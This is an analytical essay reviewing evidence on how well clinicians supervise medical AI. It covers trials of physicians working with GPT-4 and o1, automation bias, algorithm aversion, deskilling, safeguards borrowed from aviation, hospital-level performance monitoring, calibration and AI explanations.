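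For each case, the physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which group had written each answer. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%. It scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (2 to 30).

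*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial's confidence interval rules out a large benefit to doctors from GPT-4 but not a modest one. The interval's upper end, 8 points, is a g of about 0.5 if the standard deviation was 16 points, as the researchers expected. That is a little below the average benefit in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, so these physicians probably gained less than people usually gain from AI.

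The trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little from a tool that scored so well, but one possibility is that they didn't know how to use it. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the physicians typed whatever they liked. Of the 25 physicians with access, 16 had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. Physicians who used one more often gained 5 points, but with an interval from −7 to 16 this could easily be chance. The physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them.

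The scoring may also have contributed to the 16-point gap. Blank answers earned no points, so the scale rewarded people who filled in every box. A language model writes out evidence for and against three diagnoses, but a physician who is confident of the answer may not bother. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8.

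The same group's second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, was more encouraging. Physicians with GPT-4 scored clearly higher than those without it and almost as high as GPT-4 alone. The trial tested 92 physicians on decisions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. Experts agreed on the scoring rules over several rounds.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates both trials and a third by McDuff and colleagues (2025). They gave 20 physicians difficult published cases and a version of Google's PaLM 2 model adapted for medicine, and counted how often the right diagnosis appeared among ten suggestions. The last column below divides the physicians' gain from using the AI by the gap between the AI alone and the physicians without it.

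| Task | Physicians without the AI | Physicians with the AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management reasoning | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Difficult published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

Physicians with AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of the three trials, but they closed anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI. These shares are rough, especially the first, since AI may not have improved the physicians' scores at all in that trial. They still suggest that "doctors don't benefit from AI", a common summary of the diagnostic trial, was too hasty.

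### Stronger models, but no combined arm

Later studies have tested better models, but often without testing doctors who use them. Of the eight studies in the *Nature Medicine* comment, the other five compared AI alone with physicians, and the AI did better in all five. For example, Liévin and colleagues (2026) found that 95% of an AI's plans for a first visit were appropriate, compared with 72% of primary care physicians' plans. The physicians had to use an unfamiliar text chat to talk with actors playing patients, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

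The most discussed of the five began as a preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. It tested OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On the five management cases from the second GPT-4 trial, o1's median score was 86%. GPT-4 alone had scored 42%, physicians with GPT-4 41% and physicians without it 34%.

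The researchers also tested o1 on the records of real emergency patients in Boston, not just on invented or tidied-up cases. They asked it for a second opinion at three points, starting with triage, when staff first decide how urgent a case is. Physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing whether they came from o1 or a human. In the version that *Science* published in 2026, which covers 76 patients, o1's diagnosis at triage was exactly or nearly right in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the human.

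"Superhuman" was an overstatement for some of the tests. In the preprint, o1-preview scored 20 points higher on six diagnostic cases than physicians with ordinary resources, but the interval ran from 0.4 points lower to 40.9 higher. It also was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss at triage. "Superhuman" no longer appears in the title of the *Science* version. Even so, the management result is too large to dismiss, and the emergency result comes from real records.

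Neither result shows how physicians would perform with o1. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their study "reflects only model performance". In the published version, the model scored 89% on management and physicians scored 34%. If physicians closed 11% of that gap, as in the diagnostic trial, they would score about 40% with the model. If they closed 91% of it, as in the management trial, they would score about 84%. A hospital would make very different decisions in those two cases, and only a study arm in which physicians use the model could show which one applies.

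None of the eight studies used a model released in 2026, so all of them probably understate what current AI can do alone. If the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found also holds for doctors, better models should help doctors more but be harder for doctors to improve on. This is an extrapolation, but it seems safer than assuming that better models will lead doctors and AI together to outperform either alone.

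### Combinations that did beat both

Clinicians and AI can do better together than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in a study by Zöller and colleagues, the most accurate diagnoses came from groups of several humans and several AIs. The physicians and language models in the study tended to make different errors. But the researchers combined diagnoses that people and models had made separately, so nobody could override a correct one.

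Having clinicians advise the AI can also work. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Lam and colleagues, in which pooled suggestions from several clinicians improved how language models ranked possible diagnoses. The study had a limited number of cases, and pooling several doctors' opinions costs more than asking one.

These results support the premise that clinicians know things the AI gets wrong, but not the conclusion that one clinician reviewing an AI's answer will use that knowledge. How the two work together seems to matter, and Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested some alternatives with doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

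### A favourable review and its references

Olawade and colleagues are much more optimistic in their review. They claim that clinicians and AI together beat either alone on diagnostic accuracy, error reduction and efficiency, and they add in a table note that the combination does so "consistently", which the pooled experiments contradict.

The five papers they cite are weak support for such a broad claim. *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of how AI affects the work of reading medical images. Saving time is useful, but it doesn't show that radiologists and AI are more accurate together. Three others have titles about regulatory frameworks, algorithmic fairness and AI in cancer imaging. Only a 2019 paper by Patel and colleagues, on a "human–machine partnership" for reading chest X-rays, sounds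 like a direct test.

Other claims in the review have similar problems. It cites a 2018 overview of AI in radiology for the claim that radiologists and AI together have higher sensitivity and specificity than either alone. For the benefits of AI in breast screening, it cites the chest X-ray paper and a study of publication patterns. Some of its other sources are more relevant, including a 2022 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues on collaboration in medical decisions. But its 88 references include neither the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues nor the GPT-4 trial on diagnosis, although its search covered studies published up to June 2025.

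Olawade and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and that journals may favour positive findings. A review like this can be a good guide to where hospitals use AI and what problems they run into, but the meta-analyses deserve far more weight on whether clinicians and AI together do better than AI alone. The review's claim that AI improves on unaided clinicians fits the rest of the evidence much better.

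### What vignette studies can't show

Most of the medical trials above are vignette studies, in which physicians judge written cases. A clinician has already talked to the patient, decided what to examine and selected the facts that matter, so even the AI working alone starts from a clinician's summary. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to read their result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

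Vignette studies also give the physician and the AI the same text, so the physician has no extra information about the patient, which is supposed to be one of a supervisor's main advantages. If clinicians in practice often know things the AI doesn't, these studies underestimate what clinicians add.

But they may overestimate it in other ways. The physicians in the diagnostic trial took a median of almost nine minutes per case with GPT-4, and they had no other patients waiting and were told to put quality before speed. A doctor who approves AI drafts between appointments has much less time. Participants also know someone will grade their answers, which may make them check more carefully than usual, although some may try less hard because no patient can be harmed. It is hard to say which of these biases is larger.

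The choice of cases is also a problem. The diagnostic trial used six vignettes and the management trial five, so adding physicians would not show whether the results hold for other diseases. One case that the AI badly misunderstood could have changed the result. The diagnostic trial also excluded simple cases and very rare ones. McDuff and colleagues used 302 cases, but these came from a medical journal's series of diagnostic puzzles, which contain enough clues for a reader to solve them. Most patients in a clinic are less puzzling, and their records are often less complete.

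Many of the physicians in the diagnostic trial were new to language models, and each had a single one-hour session. A doctor who uses the same model every day for a year might learn where it tends to fail and supervise it better, or might come to trust it too much and stop checking its answers. The trial was too short to show which would happen, and because it used six written cases, it couldn't show whether patients recovered.

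## Can clinicians tell when the AI is wrong?

A clinician has to notice an AI's mistake before she can correct it, and working with the AI may make her worse at noticing. Lisanne Bainbridge made the original argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* summarises it as the paradox that machines built to improve a human ability end up weakening it. The radiologist with the chest-scan software faces much the same problem. Her hospital bought the software because people miss tumours, and now relies on her to catch the ones the software misses. She gets less practice at finding tumours herself, and she has to stay alert through long runs of correct outputs.

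The same paper gives a fatal example from aviation. In 2009, the automatic flight system of Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings over the Atlantic and handed control to the crew. The aircraft then stalled and crashed. The accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as one of the contributing causes.

A low correction rate and a high wrongful override rate need nearly opposite remedies. A doctor who trusts the software too much should question it more often, but that would be bad advice for a doctor who already rejects good suggestions.

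### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Clinicians with this bias correct fewer of the AI's errors, but they may also override fewer of its correct outputs. The bias therefore does the most harm when the AI is often wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

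| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The correction rate (d) is the third column, and the wrongful override rate (o) is 100% minus the second column. The last column is the result of the break-even formula, o / (d + o). The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases. At these rates, a very experienced radiologist would have improved on them very slightly, with errors in about 29% of cases, while an inexperienced one would have made them worse, with errors in about 38%.

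These figures are not reliable estimates for a real clinic. BI-RADS has several categories, and a rating one step off presumably counted as wrong, which would inflate the wrongful override rate. The researchers also chose the errors, and a real product's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. But the experiment shows that most of these radiologists, including many with long experience, followed advice that they could have seen was wrong by looking at the image.

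Language models might worsen automation bias, because fluent and confident prose can sound more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but reports no study that tested it directly. Some indirect evidence does suggest a problem. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), for example, doctors missed errors in AI-drafted messages to patients.

### An AI that kept getting worse

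In the mammography experiment, the AI's error rate was constant. Software in a hospital can also become less accurate, for instance after a technical fault or a change in the patient population. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice the decline.

Researchers asked 48 participants, whom they call physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants knew the patient's age group and sex, could replay each recording freely, and saw an AI recommendation for each one. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, with 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity, but edited its recommendations to make them less reliable after every ten recordings. Each block of ten contained five normal and five abnormal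 sounds, and a pilot study had helped the researchers make the blocks about equally difficult.

| Block | AI accuracy | The AI's errors | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above 60%, below their unaided level |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above 50%, below their unaided level |
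| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58.3% |

In the last block, the researchers added another clue by showing an image of a sound wave on screen from a different recording, so the image didn't match what participants heard.

Half the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not change significantly from block to block, so harder recordings can't explain the decline. Wrong advice made people perform worse than they would have alone. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

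In block 4, every AI recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants' accuracy of 58.3% is also the rate at which they corrected the AI. In block 1, the AI was right on nine of ten recordings, and participants were right on 8.1 on average. They therefore wrongly overrode about 21% of its correct recommendations if they always corrected its one error, and about 9% if they never did. If they corrected it 58.3% of the time, as in block 4, the figure would be 16%. With a correction rate of 58.3% and a wrongful override rate of 16%, supervision improves on the AI's accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases.

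Schlicker and colleagues propose two alternative tests of successful oversight. The supervised AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone. In block 1, participants failed the first test because they made a good AI worse. In the other three blocks, they passed the first test but did worse with the AI than a clinician would have done alone, so patients would have been better off without it.

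A clinician can follow a wrong AI without being careless. Suppose a physician classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly by herself and believes the AI is 96% accurate. If their errors are independent, she should expect the AI to be right in about 86% of the cases where they disagree, so it is sensible for her to switch to its answer. How often they disagree should alert her to a problem. She would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two recordings in ten, but she would disagree with an AI that is always wrong on about eight in ten. To notice this she has to keep count, and few people do that while concentrating on a heart murmur.

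Participants' ratings give this explanation some support. On a five-point scale, their confidence in their own classifications fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and their trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Confidence fell earlier, however. Among those who judged first, it fell even before they saw the AI's answer, although they were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

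The study has serious limits. Of the 48 participants it counts as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no difference in the analysis, but a group of 11 is too small to settle that question. Participants judged isolated recordings without examining patients or seeing their vital signs. The blocks always came in the same order. The AI's accuracy also fell very steeply until it was wrong every time, which happens with few real systems. The mismatched pictures also make it impossible to tell how much of the block 4 result came from the wrong advice alone.

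These limits could make doctors seem either worse or better at catching mistakes than they are in practice. A doctor with a real patient could order an ultrasound of the heart, which would help her. But she would also be tired and short of time, and the fault would probably be less obvious.

### Does it help to judge first?

The advice to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer is an example of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through instead of starting from the machine's answer. In the heart-sound experiment, which was designed around this idea, 24 participants judged first and could then revise their answers, while the other 24 saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording.

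Judging a recording before seeing the AI's answer did not help. The two groups performed about equally well overall, but in block 4 the group that judged first was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the reverse. This is too little evidence to conclude that judging first does harm, since the block had only ten recordings and individual scores varied widely. But it suggests that doctors can't be relied on to defend an answer they have committed to, because many of the participants who judged first wrote down the right answer and then changed it.

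Doctors' opportunity to revise their first judgment after seeing the AI's answer may be the weak point. Berger and colleagues' design removes that opportunity by leaving disagreements to a second person. Regular independent assessment may also preserve diagnostic skill, which Schlicker and colleagues give as another reason to judge first. One laboratory study seems too little reason to drop the practice, but a hospital that adopts it shouldn't assume its doctors will catch the AI's errors.

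### Rare errors and too little time

Clinicians see an AI fail less often as it gets better. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a radiologist has about a one-in-eight chance of reading 100 cases in a row without encountering an error. If she catches only half of its errors, it will seem to her to be wrong in about 1% of cases, which gives her even less reason to check carefully.

This loss of vigilance lowers the correction rate. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* cites research in which automated information changed where people looked and made them cross-check other sources less often. These findings are another reason to doubt that the correction rate stays fixed as AI improves.

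Experiments are badly suited to measuring how often clinicians catch rare AI errors. To test a 2% error rate properly, researchers would have to pay radiologists to read thousands of scans containing only a few dozen mistakes. Instead, they plant errors much more often, in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the heart sounds. People who see an error every few minutes have more chances to become suspicious than people who see one a week, so these experiments may well overestimate the share of errors that clinicians catch in practice.

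Lack of time also lowers the correction rate. A radiologist who spends three minutes on each of 1,000 scans needs 50 hours. If the hospital bought the software to save money and allows her only 10 hours, she has 36 seconds per scan. She may also override fewer correct outputs, because accepting an output is quicker than disputing it. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, says clinicians become the "final filter" for AI outputs, often with little insight into how the AI reached them.

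According to HIFA's summary, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from meaningfully questioning an AI's outputs. That seems too strong for medicine as a whole. A pathologist with half an hour for a difficult slide can question the software, but a family doctor with 40 drafted messages to approve before lunch probably can't. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* more cautiously recommends matching oversight to clinical risk, so that staff might audit administrative outputs only afterwards. That would leave more time for diagnoses and treatments.

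### Algorithm aversion

Clinicians can also trust a good AI too little. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is known to be more accurate, raises the wrongful override rate. It may also raise the correction rate, because someone who rejects most advice will reject some bad advice. A doctor's scepticism is therefore useful when the AI is poor but becomes harmful as the AI gets more accurate.

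*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested five cardiologists on 200 heart ultrasounds, with and without AI. An expert panel judged that half the ultrasounds showed severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Without AI, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI marked every severe case as high-probability, so a cardiologist who followed it would have missed none of them. But when the cardiologists had its help, the misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly.

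The AI was right about all 100 severe cases, so whenever a cardiologist still missed one, they had wrongly overridden it. Most of the errors involved low-gradient stenosis, in which the pressure difference across the valve is smaller than doctors expect in severe disease. The cardiologists kept making these errors even when the AI gave them the correct diagnosis.

This may not have been algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which would require the cardiologists to have known that the AI was more accurate than they were. They may have trusted a familiar measurement over an unfamiliar program. The AI also marked some moderate cases as high-probability, which gave them a reason to doubt it. The study had only five readers, and the AI did help them read faster and agree with one another more. But a missed severe stenosis is just as bad for the patient whether or not her doctor had a good reason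 to ignore the software.

The dermatologists described earlier also rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them, but most of the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong advice. This may be because people stick to their own answer when they have a definite reason for it, such as a pressure reading, and defer when the judgement is a matter of degree, though no experiment described here tested that. The differing results suggest that a hospital can't assume its doctors are generally too trusting or too sceptical, and has to check how they respond to each program.

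### Deskilling

A doctor who uses AI every day may gradually lose the skill she needs to supervise it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can point them out on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared how often endoscopists found adenomas without AI before and after their hospitals began using it regularly. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) reports that their detection rate without AI was 6.0 percentage points lower afterwards. If this rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, which is the usual measure, the endoscopists found adenomas in six fewer patients out of every 100.

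The study was observational and didn't randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so it can't prove that AI caused a loss of skill. Other things could have changed in the meantime. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors may also have reserved the AI for patients they considered high-risk, in which case the unaided examinations would have found fewer adenomas even if nobody's skills had changed. A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups without it on similar patients.

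Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" might be the wrong word. An endoscopist who is used to seeing a box around each adenoma may look less carefully when there are no boxes. That habit of attention might disappear after a few days of unaided work, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Ong and colleagues use the suitably cautious term "potential dependency effect".

Deskilling makes clinicians correct fewer of the AI's errors and wrongly override more of its correct outputs. Suppose the hypothetical clinician who errs in 12% of cases on her own keeps her answer 60% of the time when she is right and the AI is wrong, and 25% of the time when she is wrong and the AI is right. If their errors are independent, she corrects 53% of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs. If her own error rate then rises to 18% and she keeps her answer at the same rates as before, her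 correction rate falls only to 49%, but her wrongful override rate rises from 3% to 4.5%. The break-even AI error rate, above which her overrides prevent more errors than they cause, rises from about 5.4% to 8.4%, mostly because her new mistakes lead to more wrongful overrides.

Ong and colleagues worry more about young doctors, who may never acquire the skill. They call this "never-skilling", as opposed to "mis-skilling", which is learning to do something wrongly. Unlike an experienced endoscopist, who can practise what she once knew, a trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier skill to recover. An exam that allows AI wouldn't reveal the problem.

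### What aviation did about it

Aviation has had decades to deal with these problems. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, written partly by members of the flight safety department at the German airline Lufthansa, describes an "automation paradox" in which automation erodes pilots' skill and awareness, creating demand for more automation, which erodes them further. A senior pilot called some younger pilots affected by this "children of the magenta line" because they depended on the coloured course line on cockpit displays.

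The aviation industry responded with training and rules. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low. Pilots record figures such as altitude and remaining fuel at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they do. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration tells pilots to check continuously whether automated outputs are reasonable.

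*Flight rules for clinical AI* adapts these ideas for medicine. Doctors would treat a minimum number of cases without AI, and hospitals would use those cases to measure the doctors' skills. Simulations would include AI failures, and staff would occasionally face "surprise breaks" from using AI. Trainees might not get access to AI until they had basic competence. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme offers some precedent, as it regularly tests the accuracy of the people who grade its images. Most doctors take no such test after their specialty exams.

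These proposals are sensible but untested, and unaided practice can harm patients. A competent pilot can probably fly by hand on a clear day without much added risk to the passengers. But if AI raises an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate by ten percentage points, and her hospital asks her to do one examination in ten without it, about one patient in every 100 will go home with an adenoma that the AI would have helped her find. The hospital could avoid most of this harm by testing its staff on recorded examinations, or by having the AI check the unaided examinations afterwards and calling back any patients whose adenomas were missed.

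The analogy has other limits, some of which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. Patients vary far more than aircraft of the same model, and aviation has better-funded central bodies to enforce its rules. Automatic landing systems also have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them. A language model has no such certified limits and can give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. Aviation hasn't solved the problem either. In 2013, more than a decade after the reforms had become standard practice, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 wrongly configured the system that controlled their airspeed and relied on it, and the aircraft crashed at San Francisco.

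### Four conditions for effective supervision

Van de Sande and colleagues say real oversight requires knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. According to Duke Health, they want hospitals to secure these conditions at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, instead of relying on individuals to stay vigilant.

Each condition addresses a failure described above. Knowing where the AI tends to fail should reduce both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because the clinician can then be sceptical about the right cases. Time lets her examine those cases properly. Authority and the ability to intervene let her correct an error she notices, rather than only doubt the AI privately. *Beyond Automation* has a similar list that adds training, audits and escalation pathways, which are agreed routes for taking a disagreement to somebody more senior. It warns that without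 them, a process described as human-in-the-loop can still be led by the machine.

The heart-sound experiment is a useful test of the four conditions, although it was not designed as one. Participants could take as long as they liked over each recording, nobody penalised them for disagreeing with the AI, and they could overrule it with a click, so they had time, authority and the ability to intervene. They also knew how the AI had performed in validation, but that knowledge was out of date, and most of them still didn't notice that the AI was failing.

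So the conditions look necessary but not sufficient, unless "knowledge" includes how well the system is working *now*. A clinician at the bedside can hardly find that out for herself, because she sees a small share of the cases and often never learns how they turned out.

### What can the hospital see that the clinician can't?

Suppose an AI's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% after a hospital replaces its scanners. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a month and catches half the errors will notice about two a month instead of one, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. If the hospital checks 1,000 scans against confirmed diagnoses, it will find about 40 errors instead of 20, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Monitoring here means tracking a system's performance over many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls it systemic oversight, as opposed to the real-time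 oversight of a radiologist who corrects one patient's report.

Monitoring can also reveal errors that no clinician has a chance to review. In 2025, KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* described an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and reminds doctors to discuss their wishes with them. The algorithm became seven percentage points worse at these predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, a problem found by a routine technical check. According to Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. Oncologists can dismiss a reminder they think is wrong, but in these cases they had no reminder to review.

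*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of devices or for one group of patients. If the AI starts missing disease in a group that makes up 5% of patients, no single doctor may see enough of them to notice a pattern. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argue that a single reviewer is badly placed to detect harm to patients who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The hospital can compare results between groups, but only if it records which patients belong to each.

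Few hospitals seem to do this thoroughly. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinician oversight after launch. At least in print, these projects gave much less attention to oversight after launch than before it. This doesn't show that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, as Yesil concludes, because researchers may leave routine arrangements out of their papers, and doctors may have checked every output without anyone calling it a formal mechanism.

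Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of US hospitals were using AI-enabled imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of 22 studies, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess their AI's accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the work of law professor W. Nicholson Price II, who thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation, a view supported by the evidence on how many errors clinicians miss.

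Hospitals that monitor an AI often have to wait to learn whether its predictions were right. *Validation is not enough* estimates that it takes days to weeks to confirm whether a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that one widely used program is designed to predict. In the meantime, a hospital can watch indirect signals, such as how often the program raises an alert, how much of its input data is missing and how quickly staff respond. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI in use. Monitoring is also expensive. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked KFF Health News whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

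The rate at which clinicians override the AI is another quick but ambiguous signal. A low rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking. In the heart-sound experiment, participants followed about 42% of the recommendations in the block where every recommendation was wrong, so the override rate would have understated the problem.

Judging first could be more useful here than it was for catching individual errors. If clinicians record an answer before they see the AI's, the hospital can count disagreements that the AI hasn't influenced. In the earlier illustration, the physician who is right 80% of the time would go from disagreeing with the AI on about two recordings in ten to eight. She might blame herself, but a hospital that saw the same jump among all its physicians would have good reason to suspect the software. Hospitals could get much of this benefit by asking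 for independent answers in a small random sample of cases, which would take far less of doctors' time.

Someone also has to act on the monitoring results. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which drew up a checklist for the UK's National Health Service from earlier deployments, found that few of them had specified in advance how to monitor the AI or when to stop using it, and that staff often had no clear route for raising a disagreement with the software. If a hospital has never decided what error rate would make it switch its AI off, it may spend months debating what to do after discovering that the rate has doubled.

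## How should the AI, the clinician and the patient communicate?

A hospital that monitors its AI can find out that the error rate has doubled, but a radiologist reading one scan has to work from what the software shows her. The simplest output is an answer, such as "suspicious". If she disagrees, the answer alone doesn't help her tell whether she or the software is wrong. Other outputs let her check more, as these examples for the spot in the left lung show.

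| Output | Example | What the radiologist can check | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Suspicious" | Whether she agrees | Why the software disagrees with her |
| Probability | 20% chance of cancer | Whether the case is close enough to deserve more time | Whether 20% is the right figure |
| Highlighted region | A heat map over part of the lung | Whether the software responded to the spot or to a rib | Why that region looked suspicious |
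| Reasons | "Irregular edge, new since the last scan" | Whether each statement is true | Whether the software really reached its answer that way |
| List of disagreements | "Radiologist: scar. Software: tumour." | Which findings they read differently | Whether they share a mistake |

### Calibration

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often patients given that probability have the disease. Of 100 spots that the software scores at 20%, about 20 should be cancer. Well-calibrated software may still fail to distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. If 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a program that gives every patient a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which patients have it.

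A calibrated score lets the radiologist combine it with what she knows about the patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her hospital does a biopsy when the chance of cancer is above 10%. The software scores the spot at 20%, so the odds of cancer are 1 to 4. She knows from the referral letter that the patient once had tuberculosis. Among patients with spots like this one, that history is four times as common in those whose spot is harmless as in those who have cancer. She divides the odds by four, which gives 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6%. She can reasonably skip the biopsy and repeat the scan in a few months.

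Now suppose the software is badly calibrated, and 50 of every 100 spots with a score of 20% are cancer. The true odds are 1 to 1 before she reads the letter and 1 to 4 afterwards, which is a 20% chance of cancer. Her reasoning was sound, but the patient needed a biopsy and didn't get one. She couldn't have detected the problem from a single scan, so the hospital should also check calibration.

Calibration can also fail without any change to the software. If the hospital moves the program from a clinic where 5% of patients have cancer to a screening service where 1% do, a patient who scores 20% will have only about a 5% chance of cancer, even if the program separates sick from healthy patients as well as before.

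We know little about how clinicians respond to an AI's certainty scores. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review examined this. In one, seeing the AI's level of certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because of automation bias. In the other, when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts.

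### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

In this research, an explanation is anything meant to show how the AI reached its output. Of 13 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, five found that explanations improved clinicians' performance, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. Explanations should help clinicians catch errors by exposing the bad reasoning behind a wrong answer, but in three studies they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, presumably because a wrong answer is more persuasive when it comes with a reason.

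Highlighting the regions that influenced an AI's prediction seems to add little to the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted the areas that had influenced it. The further 0.8-point rise could easily be chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the AI's answers and 82.7% with explanations as well, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

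Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation, as well as its diagnosis, was right.

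| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often they followed a right diagnosis | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

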